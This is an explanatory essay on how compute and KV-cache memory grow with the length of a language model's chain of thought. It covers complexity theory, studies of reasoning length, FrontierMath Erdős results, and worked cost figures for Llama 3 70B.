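# The compute and memory costs of very long chains of thought in language models, and when they become practical

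## Serial reasoning and the claim about its cost

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes to itself before it answers. On a hard problem, the reasoning models that AI companies have offered since late 2024 write thousands or tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes computation to produce and occupies memory until the chain ends. Because the model writes tokens one after another, each also adds to the wait. How steeply these demands rise with length determines whether anyone would run a chain of a million or a billion tokens, and who could afford to.

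### How a model writes a chain of thought

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers, usually between a few dozen and a little over a hundred. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The model uses the final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass.

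Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. The layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v from each token's vector. To update the newest token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token so far, and gives token j a weight proportional to exp(q·k_j/√d), where d is the dimension of the key vectors and the weights add up to one. The layer then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, so a token whose key fits the query well contributes a lot and most others contribute almost nothing. In full attention, the update for every token uses all earlier tokens.

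Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change. The software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with each new token, and with full attention the model uses all of it to compute the next one.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can attend to at once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, has a window of one million tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in a forum comment that a longer chain presumably triggers compaction, in which the system replaces the context with a shorter summary and continues from that. He suspects that chains perform worse after that point than their earlier performance would suggest.

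During prefill, a transformer can process thousands of prompt tokens at once in each layer because they are all available at the start. During decode, it generates tokens one at a time, each with its own pass through the model, and it cannot start computing token 501 until it has chosen token 500. Extra chips can shorten each pass somewhat, but in ordinary decoding they cannot run the passes in parallel.

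That restriction also makes a chain of thought useful. *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*, a forum post about how much reasoning fits into one token position, points out that the number of layers puts a known limit on how many sequential steps a model can perform in a single forward pass. When the model writes a token and takes it back in as input, it can run through all its layers again. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore perform up to a million layer-steps, each depending on the one before.

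Before 2024, models wrote short chains of thought, mostly a few hundred tokens, like a worked solution in a textbook. Reinforcement learning led to longer ones. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, lets it attempt each one many times, and adjusts it so that the chains that led to correct answers become more probable. Nobody specifies what the chains should look like, but those in which the model tries an approach, catches an error and goes back tend to end in the right answer more often than those in which it sticks with its first idea. They are also longer, so training for correctness can lengthen the chains as a side effect. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were trained this way. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes this kind of training as arguably the only major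 breakthrough between GPT-4 and o3.

### What counts as a serial chain

In a serial chain, the model writes tokens one after another, each with access to the ones before it. The chain's length is the number of tokens the model itself has written. Token counts can also be large without a long serial chain.

In the most common case, parallel sampling, the operator runs many independent chains on one problem and then picks an answer by majority vote or a quality test. A thousand chains of 10,000 tokens each add up to ten million tokens, but with enough chips they finish in the time the slowest chain takes. None of them can build on what another has found. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call problems that split up this way "wide" and problems whose steps depend on one another "deep". They observe that solving many easy puzzles may take as much total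 computation as solving one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones. They hypothesize that for many important tasks, including reasoning and decision making, more parallel computation will not be enough by itself. In their view, this is also why language models stalled on hard mathematics until chains of thought supplied the intermediate steps.

The theory behind this is respectable, but it depends on P ≠ NC, a conjecture that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved. Liu and colleagues grant that one can in principle trade depth for width, but the circuit would have to be exponentially wider, which makes the trade impractical. The complexity results also don't establish which real research problems are deep.

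A long prompt is different from a long chain of thought. A model given a million tokens of legal documents and a question processes the documents in prefill and then might write a 200-token answer. Its KV cache is very large, but its chain is only as long as the answer. A million-token context window therefore doesn't prove that a model can reason usefully for a million tokens.

The total token count of an agent's run overstates how much serial reasoning the model did. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. It writes a command, a program executes the command, the output goes into the context, and the model continues. In a long coding session, much of the context consists of files, error messages and web pages that the model did not write. Those tokens take up room in the cache like any others, but the model processes them by prefill, and part of the elapsed time is spent waiting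 for the tools. The run is still partly serial, because later commands depend on earlier results. If the agent hands out subtasks to copies of itself, the total also includes parallel work.

### The exchange of January 2025

The LessWrong post described a slow and a fast scenario for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could take over more than 95% of the economy's work from people at a competitive cost. In the fast scenario, developers mostly stop running a task a thousand times and keeping the best result, and instead train systems that can think productively for long periods. In the slow scenario, problems that take people more than a few hours remain especially hard for AI.

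Much of the discussion under the post was about which of these to expect. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has published forecasts of very rapid progress, argued with Thane Ruthenis, who two months later posted a sceptical forecast titled *A Bear Case*. One of Ruthenis's complaints was that the models of the day, including o1, gained too little from extra time, whereas people do far better on a problem when they spend longer on it.

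Kokotajlo asked what would count as evidence against this. Ruthenis first named the invention of a new field of science, and Kokotajlo objected that by then there would be little time left to do anything about it. The second proposal was more measurable. It was a model for which the complexity of the research problems it can solve

- rises more or less without bound as it gets more serial computation,
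- rises much faster with serial than with parallel computation, and
- demands human attention that stays constant or grows very slowly.

Ruthenis included the comparison with parallel computation to exclude the method of sampling thousands of chains and returning the most frequent answer, which is possibly how OpenAI's o3 had got its best benchmark scores.

Kokotajlo then suggested a more everyday test: he would hand an AI his notes on an alignment research agenda, and it would carry out the work and write up the results, with one 20-minute conversation a day to check in. Would that come earlier or later than the other milestone? Probably at about the same time, Ruthenis answered, though possibly earlier and in an unconvincing form, since the task has a fixed length and a model might get through it on learned templates. It could also come later, and the reason given for that is the argument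 about cost:

1. Researchers find a method that reliably and indefinitely extends the amount of serial computation a reasoning model can use productively.
2. At first, the method's demands on computation or memory grow very fast with the length of the chain.
3. Fairly solid experimental evidence and theoretical arguments for boundless scaling can appear quickly, before anyone has made the algorithms efficient.
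4. So the demonstration comes well before chains that last for weeks and before wide adoption, which is when somebody like Kokotajlo would get to use the thing.

Ruthenis offered all of this as a speculative example of how events might unfold, without giving figures or having a particular algorithm in mind, and added only that it seemed more plausible than the scenario in which Kokotajlo's assistant arrives first.

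The predicted delay depends mostly on Premise 2. If compute and memory requirements grew only in proportion to length, a chain ten times as long would need ten times as much of each, and the gap between a first demonstration and a product would be an ordinary matter of price and chip supply. But "very fast" could describe many growth rates. In a standard transformer, the attention computation over a whole chain grows roughly with the square of its length, and the KV cache grows in proportion to its length. Both requirements are severe at a billion tokens, but their growth is far from exponential. Premise 1 can fail however fast these requirements grow. If extra tokens stop helping beyond some length, reducing the resources needed to generate them has no benefit.

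There is some tension in premise 3. If very long chains are too expensive to run, nobody can have seen one succeed, so the evidence for boundless scaling has to come from shorter chains and an argument that the trend continues. Ord's remark about compaction is a reason for caution, because a trend that researchers measured inside the context window may change once the chain outgrows it. The conclusion also depends on efficient algorithms taking a while to find, and Ruthenis does not estimate how long. It is also unclear whether "weeks-long" means weeks of running time or work that would take a person weeks. If it means running time, two weeks of uninterrupted writing comes to about 85 million tokens at the 70 tokens per second that another participant in the thread assumed for a model of the time.

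### The billion-token milestone

Kokotajlo then went further and asked whether a hypothetical result would count. In his scenario, somebody shows within a year that a model's results improve with serial length across MATH (a benchmark of competition problems for school students), International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and FrontierMath (a collection of difficult and mostly unpublished problems from the research institute Epoch AI). The experimenters allow the model 10 tokens, then 100, then 1,000, and so on. At a million serial tokens, it solves MATH and some easy Olympiad problems. At around a billion, it starts to solve a decent share of the medium-difficulty FrontierMath problems.

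The reply was that mathematics alone would not be enough. A model could succeed there by writing a candidate proof, checking it with a proof verifier that it had learned internally, and starting over if the proof failed. Proof verifiers have compact specifications, so a model could plausibly learn one. Ruthenis thought this method would mostly fail the requirement that serial computation beat parallel computation. A billion-token chain made up of 100,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each is parallel sampling done in sequence. The same attempts would do as well in 100,000 separate chains and would finish in a tiny fraction of the time.

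Ruthenis thought a more open-ended task that calls for research taste would be better evidence. One candidate was the task set of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The model would have to complete significantly more of the set with a billion tokens than with a million. In a later edit, Ruthenis allowed that mathematics would also count if a sample of the chain showed the model approaching the problem strategically, provided that the chain was still legible and had no meaning hidden in a private code.

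Kokotajlo pointed out that published chains on hard mathematics already seemed to contain qualitative thinking, with many failed attempts and backtracking, and did not look like brute-force proof search. Ruthenis, who was experimenting with R1's chains at the time, agreed that they did not look like brute force, but did not find in them the kind of strategy that a productive billion-token chain would need. Kokotajlo tentatively expected something like the milestone to arrive before AGI.

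"Medium" difficulty is a less reliable standard than it sounds. FrontierMath groups its problems into tiers by difficulty. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, another forum post, reports that in OpenAI's own tests its small model o3-mini, on the high setting, solved 28% of the supposedly challenging third tier, barely below its average for the whole set. The post's guess is that a similar share of the problems in each tier needed few ideas. If so, a model can solve some medium and even hard problems without long deliberation, and o3-mini did so with chains far shorter than a billion tokens.

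### Possible, practical, widely available

The argument about cost depends on the difference between showing that very long chains work and being able to use them. Ruthenis joined weeks-long chains and wide adoption with "and/or", but one can happen without the other, so it helps to separate three thresholds.

A chain of thought of a given length counts as possible once someone has run one, at any price, and got a correct result that shorter chains on the same problem do not reliably reach. The comparison with shorter chains is essential because anyone can make a model write a huge number of tokens by never letting it stop. The relevant measure is the productive length, the length up to which more tokens still raise the chance of a correct result.

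A very long chain of thought becomes practical once its result justifies the money and the wait for some class of tasks, compared with running a shorter chain, running many chains in parallel, or paying a person. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* includes a similar condition among its signs of fast progress, that people are giving AI systems longer and longer tasks and finding the wait and cost worthwhile. This will vary by task, so a chain that costs $50,000 might be well worth buying for a chip design but not for a tax return.

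Very long serial reasoning is widely available once ordinary customers can buy it for ordinary work and providers have the hardware to serve many of them at once. The closest sign in the LessWrong post is adoption beyond early adopters, but the post notes that inertia, regulatory friction and entrenched interests can also delay adoption, and none of these depends on chain length. Because availability depends on supply, a laboratory could find billion-token chains worth running for its own research long before it had enough chips to offer them to anyone else.

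## What longer chains buy, and where the gains stop

Premise 1 of the argument about cost requires that a model can benefit from extra serial steps without limit. Complexity theory supports this in principle, because the set of problems a transformer can solve keeps growing with the length of its chain. Measurements on real models are less encouraging, but most of them cover chains of a few thousand tokens, so they are weak evidence about chains of a million.

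### Depth by writing

A person given five cups in a row and a list of n instructions for rearranging them can find the final order by applying the instructions one at a time, remembering only the current order. A transformer that has to answer immediately gets a single forward pass, with the same number of layers for ten instructions as for ten million. If it can first write a chain of thought, it can work as the person does, writing down the order after each instruction and reading it back for the next.

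Complexity theorists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of n. The class P, believed to be much larger, contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n. Earlier work had shown that a transformer without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, and most theorists believe that the cup problem lies outside that class.

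Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a chain of t tokens adds when t may grow with n. If t grows only like the logarithm of n, it adds very little. A chain proportional to n is enough for the cup problem, and for anything else that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do while reading the input once. If t may grow as any power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their general result is

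TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the set that a transformer solves with t tokens of chain of thought. With t tokens, a transformer can solve every problem in TIME(t), but no problem that needs more than about t² + n² Turing machine steps, where n is the length of the input.

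Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion using circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. With T chain-of-thought tokens, a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can, however deep the circuit is. They also trained small transformers to compose permutations (the cup problem), square numbers repeatedly and evaluate circuits. A few layers were enough with a chain of thought, but without one the models needed far more layers or failed altogether.

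The claim that chains add power rests on unproved assumptions, chiefly that TC⁰ is smaller than P and than certain classes between them. The proofs also idealise the model. Merrill and Sabharwal assume, among other things, a modified normalisation step and numerical precision that grows slowly with chain length. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

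A constant number of layers limits a model only when n is large enough, and the n required can be very large. A model could combine 10,000 cup instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 14 rounds, which in principle fits comfortably into 100 layers.

### One long chain against many short ones

Ruthenis wanted a model that gains much more from serial computation than from parallel computation. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built a task on which this happens. The model gets the edges of two separate graphs with the same shape, listed in random order and with random labels. It also gets a starting node and one possible target in each graph, and has to name the target connected to the start, which it would get right half the time by guessing.

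Their first theorem shows that one chain whose length grows as a power of n solves every instance, while a majority vote over chains of constant length does no better than guessing on large graphs, even if the number of chains grows as any power of n. The vote fails because a constant-depth circuit can compute a majority over many short chains, so the whole procedure stays inside TC⁰. This result again relies on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory.

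Voting over chains of ten tokens is unrealistic, so Mirtaheri and colleagues also studied longer chains. They replaced the transformer with a simpler abstraction, a searcher that can only look up the neighbours of nodes it has already found. The graph is a row of d junctions. From each junction, a path of length l and another of length 2l lead to the next one, and the searcher cannot tell them apart in advance. With slightly more than 2ld lookups, it almost surely reaches the end when d is large. With slightly fewer than 1.5ld, it is barely better than a coin toss, and a majority vote then needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with d. Shortening the chain by little more than a quarter therefore makes voting impractical on large graphs. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove this exponential gap only for the searcher. They give reasons to think that transformers behave like it, and they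 test this, but they have no proof.

The tests used four-layer transformers trained on three kinds of worked examples: the shortest path to the target, a path that may include detours, and the complete record of a search, including wrong turns. On graphs with a depth parameter of 5, the model trained on search records found a valid route every time. The model trained on paths with possible detours succeeded 11.16% of the time, and the one trained on shortest paths 0.0%. The shortest-path model has to guess at each junction, and its success rate follows the formula 1/(3·4^(d−1)), which is one in 768 at depth 5 and about one in 790,000 at depth 10. An operator can sample that many chains in parallel, but a single chain that searches does the same job.

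The model trained on paths sometimes recovered from a wrong turn by backtracking, although its training examples contained no backtracking. When the researchers repeatedly retrained it on its own successful answers, its rate of valid routes at depth 3 rose from about 21% to 92% in four rounds, and its chains got longer. Reinforcement learning produced the same lengthening in o1 and R1, but this experiment is small enough to inspect.

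Three open models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a graph of this type. They needed chains of roughly a thousand tokens to do better than chance, and voting over more chains hardly helped below that length. Even on this task, which was designed to favour long chains, extra length brought diminishing returns once a chain was long enough to walk through the graph. Using more chains then became the more efficient way to raise accuracy.

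### How the required length grows

The circuit theorems mostly establish what a chain of a given length can do. The shortest chain that suffices would be more useful to know for planning. A classical result shows that for any chain length, some problems need a chain at least that long, but its method rarely yields a useful lower bound for specific problems of practical interest.

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, get such bounds from the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), a model of how much information a transformer can move while it produces one token. If the text so far is split in two at any point, the first part can influence the next token only through a summary of *a* bits or through attention to at most *b* individual tokens. Both *a* and *b* stay fixed however long the input gets.

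Three tasks need a chain at least proportional to the size of the input. Majority is deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. Triplet matching is looking for two numbers in a list that, added to the last number, give a multiple of some m. Reachability is deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another. The proofs use the pigeonhole principle: if there are more than 2^a possible first parts of the input, at least two must produce the same a-bit summary. Tomlinson and colleagues fill both with the same decoy tokens, so that attention can't distinguish them either, and then choose an ending for which the correct answers differ. The transformer has the same information in both cases, so it writes the same chain and gets one of them wrong. The construction needs enough decoys to last the whole chain, and these three tasks have room for them.

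Some hard tasks behave differently. To follow a sequence of k pointers through a long table, a model needs only about k tokens, however big the table is.

One set of experiments tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on inputs of 5 to 101 elements, with 500 instances of each size. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and its token use rose roughly linearly with input size. At 101 elements, Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the majority and triplet-matching tasks, yet its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%. Much of that length is unnecessary. With its internal reasoning off and an instruction to think in exactly 200 words, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on triplet matching and reachability at 101 elements, while 50 or 100 words closed only part of the gap to near-perfect accuracy.

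Linear growth is mild enough that, at Gemini's rate of around 85 tokens per element, a million-token chain would count the ones in a string of about 12,000 digits. A one-line program, however, does this instantly. Tomlinson and colleagues note that their model leaves out tools, and this omission matters a lot when judging the practical value of long chains. A model that writes 70 tokens per second takes about four hours to carry out a million steps in text, while an ordinary processor can do a million simple steps in around a millisecond. An agent that can run code therefore has little reason to execute a known algorithm token by token. It still needs the chain for work that nobody can hand to a program in advance, such as deciding which approach to try next based on how the last one failed.

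### Which real problems are serial

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* attempts to describe how common this step-by-step structure is in real-world problems. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call a problem parallel if, for inputs of size n, circuits with a reasonable number of gates can solve it at a depth that grows only like a power of log n. Otherwise, they call it inherently serial. They hypothesize that inherently serial problems include predicting cellular automata and systems of many moving bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

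The case that there is no general shortcut is stronger for Rule 110 and idealised billiard balls than for mathematics. Rule 110 is a row of cells that update according to eight simple rules. Both systems can imitate any computer, so a general shortcut for either would give one for every computation that finishes in polynomial time, which theorists consider very unlikely. For mathematics, the claim that there is no shortcut is a conjecture about a loosely defined set of questions.

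Liu and colleagues acknowledge that seriality is a worst-case property, so a parallel method may still handle most instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. They also say that for problems harder than P, the total amount of computation matters more than its order. That exception may matter for research, because searching for a proof of limited length is generally believed to be harder than P, and a search can often be divided among many workers. Ruthenis had a similar suspicion about using proof search as a test.

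The chain length a problem requires also depends on the model. A network that has more layers, or makes better use of its layers, does more computation per token, so it can solve a problem of the same size with a shorter chain. This is consistent with the theorems, which describe how chain length must grow with input size but don't specify the constant factors.

### Productive length

A problem may need a long chain that a given model can't use well. Productive length depends on both the model and the kind of problem. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time with 10,000 tokens, 55% with 50,000 and 55% with 200,000. Its productive length on those problems is around 50,000 tokens, and the last 150,000 did not improve its accuracy.

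Several studies have found that accuracy peaks or levels off at quite modest chain lengths. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sorted R1's attempts at problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, into five groups by length. On a number of problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several answers by the same model to the same question. On mathematics benchmarks, picking the answer with the shortest chain beat picking one at random by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average. Picking the longest lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all benchmarks.

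These comparisons don't show that the extra tokens lowered accuracy. A model stops when it has found the answer and keeps going when it hasn't, so the long chains may be long because the model was already failing. To test whether length itself causes errors, an experimenter has to control the length instead of letting the model decide when to stop.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. First, they asked models to reason within budgets such as 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Second, they let each model choose its own length, took five answers per question and ranked them from shortest to longest. One of their tasks mentions an apple and an orange, includes as many as five irrelevant mathematical statements, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two.

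Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect on this with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer, in both set-ups. When the distractors were snippets of Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80% with larger budgets. Longer reasoning therefore appears to be harmful in itself for this model. R1's accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but no such fall appeared when the researchers set the budget, so much of that decline may reflect R1 getting lost on particular attempts. OpenAI's o3 improved with a larger budget on the version with Python code.

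The experiment shows that longer reasoning can make an answer worse even when the question is trivial, because the model keeps trying to use everything in the prompt. It is weak evidence about research mathematics, though. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out this failure, and the same models stayed highly accurate with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. The chains were also only thousands of tokens long, and the models date from 2025.

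Later work is mixed on how general the decline is. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Wu and co-authors argue that each problem has an optimal length, and reproduce the peak with a simple model where a problem breaks down into subtasks and errors accumulate. Tomlinson and colleagues also cite findings that more reasoning tends to help, especially on harder tasks. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a 2026 survey, also attributes the decline to accumulating errors and places the turning point at a limit that varies by model.

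### Errors over many steps

The arithmetic of accumulating errors is simple. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue, optimistically, that a seemingly negligible gain on a benchmark of short questions can make the feasible task much longer. With s, the chance of completing the task, at 50%, a model that is right 99% of the time manages about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time manages about 690, ten times as many. But by the same formula, a model that completes a million steps half the time can make only about one error in 1.4 million steps, and for a billion steps, about one in 1.4 billion.

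To see how real models compare, Sinha and colleagues used a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn names one or more words, and the model looks up their values and adds them to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without thinking tokens, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

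The error rate also rose as the task went on, which the formula does not allow for. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history in the model's context. When they corrected every earlier answer, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so some of the loss comes from the length of the context alone. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they inserted more. They call this second effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly continues an error-filled record with more errors. The effect also appeared in larger models.

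Models trained to think before answering did not, and they also completed many more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four steps, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. If GPT-5's errors were evenly spread and it never corrected any, that would mean about one error in 3,000 steps. This is a 2025 figure for a toy task, and newer models presumably do better, but one in a billion is still very far off.

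Whether this distance matters depends on whether the model can detect its mistakes, and the formula assumes it can't. In a running total, a wrong sum looks just like a right one and spoils everything after it. In a proof or a program, a checker can reject a bad step and the model can redo it, so the mistake uses extra tokens but doesn't ruin the result. Long chains should therefore work best on tasks with frequent, reliable checks. Losing earlier material is harder to repair, because a model that no longer makes good use of its record of a dead end from 300,000 tokens ago may explore it again. The drop with a corrected history occurred after only 100 short exchanges, and it is uncertain how the effect develops over millions of tokens.

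### Large budgets on open problems

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of whether very long reasoning helps, since no shorter chain has solved them and a computer can check the result. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures, nearly all posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős and all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. To score, a system must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

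In the benchmark run, each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further, less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and some changes to the agent. Across all attempts, the model resolved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that only the two conjectures resolved in the benchmark run count as a score.

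| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost and working time of the successes |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 (5 h) to $271 (19 h) |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 (8 h) to $249 (17 h) |
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 (27 h) and $1,384 (84 h) |
| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 (20 h) |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 (41 h) |

Spending eleven times as much resolved only three more conjectures, which suggests steeply diminishing returns, but the larger sum paid for more attempts as well as longer ones. All the successes on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300, which suggests that length helped. Luck also helped. The benchmark attempt on conjecture 548 failed at the spending limit, while another attempt succeeded for $363. Attempts that reached the limit had really spent $545 to $572, because OpenAI had not yet published its prices and the benchmark run metered GPT-6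 Astra at too low a rate. On conjecture 1, the two successful attempts seem to have found essentially the same argument, but one cost more than three times as much as the other. Because attempts vary so much, starting several and keeping the first that succeeds is a serious alternative to letting one run longer. But 172 attempts on 56 of the 63 conjectures that GPT-6 Astra did not resolve produced nothing.

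This is not the most AI can solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from any source by 29 October 2026, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions did not come from runs under the benchmark's limits, so they can't extend the comparison of results with budgets.

The 84-hour disproof of conjecture 1 is the longest of these successful runs, but it was not necessarily a single chain of thought. The agent could delegate work to subagents, and part of the time went to running Lean and other programs. Adamczewski and Bloom report the cost in dollars and the hours for each success, but not how many tokens the model wrote in sequence. At 70 tokens per second, a single model writing without a break for 84 hours would produce about 21 million tokens, but the actual serial chain could be much shorter. On an earlier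 benchmark of open conjectures, an agent with subagents did no better than a simple one without them, which is weak evidence that delegation contributed little here.

The token figure is clearer for Epoch AI's separate collection of open problems. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch gives each attempt a budget of one million output tokens, with compaction where necessary, and runs every problem four times. The listed tools are Python, a command line and web search, with no mention of subagents, so an attempt that used its full budget would be close to a serial chain of a million tokens, apart from the compaction. The million tokens is a limit, not a measured length. AI companies may well have run longer chains internally, but Epoch AI complained in September 2026 that they had disclosed little about how they got their most impressive mathematical results.

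## How computation and memory grow with length

The compute and memory that a long chain of thought needs can be calculated from a model's dimensions, using a few formulas that apply to any standard transformer with full attention. The leading AI companies don't publish these dimensions for their current models, so this section uses Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has 80 layers and represents each token as a vector of 8,192 numbers.

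The model could not run the longest chains because they exceed its context window. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives a context length of 128,000 tokens for the model's successor, Llama 3.1 70B, which has the same dimensions. For chains longer than that, the figures describe what a model with these dimensions would need if its context window were long enough.

### Operations

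Most of the work on a token is multiplying its vector by large tables of weights. As Finn explains in *Inference Arithmetic*, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token, or 140 billion for the example model. This number is the same for the tenth token and the ten-millionth. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of their weights, so for them N counts only the active parameters.

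The work for attention depends on the token's position. Each layer has 64 attention heads, which run the attention operation side by side on vectors of 128 numbers each (64 × 128 = 8,192, the full width). To compare a query with one earlier key, a head multiplies 128 pairs of numbers and adds up the results, which takes about 2 × 128 operations. It needs about as many again to add in that token's value. Over all heads, this comes to 4 × width for each earlier token, so a token at position t needs

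4 × layers × width × t

operations for attention, or about 2.6 million times t. At position 53,000, attention takes as much work as the weights do. At position one million, the next token costs about 20 times as much as the first one did, and at position one billion nearly 19,000 times as much. The cost of one more token grows linearly.

The total for a chain of T tokens is the sum over all positions. Their average is T/2, so the total comes to about

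2NT + 2 × layers × width × T²

Finn's formula for processing a prompt has twice the attention term, because it also counts pairs in which a token would attend to a later one. Without that doubling, the two terms are equal when T = N / (layers × width), which is about 107,000 tokens for the example model. Compute grows roughly in proportion to length for chains much shorter than that, and roughly in proportion to the square of length for chains much longer. The crossover point varies much less than model size does. It is about 36,000 tokens for a typical model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 196,000 for Llama 3.1 405B.

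This growth is quadratic, so a chain ten times as long requires 100 times as much computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget buys a chain only about three times as long. With exponential growth, computation would multiply by a fixed factor each time the chain grew by a fixed number of tokens. If it doubled with every extra 10,000 tokens, a million-token chain would require more than 10²⁹ times as much computation as a 10,000-token one, and no conceivable progress in hardware would make that practical.

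Because of quadratic growth, one long chain also takes more computation than the same number of tokens split into separate chains. The 100,000 proof attempts in the earlier example, at 10,000 tokens each, would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations on the example model as separate chains. As a single chain with full attention, they would take 1.3 × 10²⁴, or about 8,600 times as many.

### The size of the cache

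In Llama 3 70B, the 64 heads work in groups of eight, and each group shares one set of keys and values. The model therefore stores keys and values for only 8 heads per layer, which are called KV heads. The size of the KV cache in bytes is

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × T

The 2 at the front is there because the model stores both a key and a value. If each number takes 16 bits, or two bytes, the example model needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 328 KB. At a million tokens, the cache takes up 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB taken up by the model's weights. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory, so holding the cache would take five H100s for a million-token chain and 4,096 for a billion-token chain.

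| Length of the chain (tokens) | Operations with the weights | Operations for attention | KV cache at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 10.5 GB |
| 1 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 328 GB |
| 60 million | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 19.7 TB |
| 1 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 328 TB |

The cache formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the cache need not grow in proportion to model size. Llama 3.1 405B has almost six times as many parameters as the example model, but its cache is only about 1.6 times as large, because it has more layers but the same number of KV heads (8), each the same size.

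*Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) notes that the KV cache grows linearly with the length of the chain, but that the model has to access all of it for every new token. The total amount of data that the chip reads over the whole chain therefore grows quadratically, though people often say mistakenly that the cache itself does.

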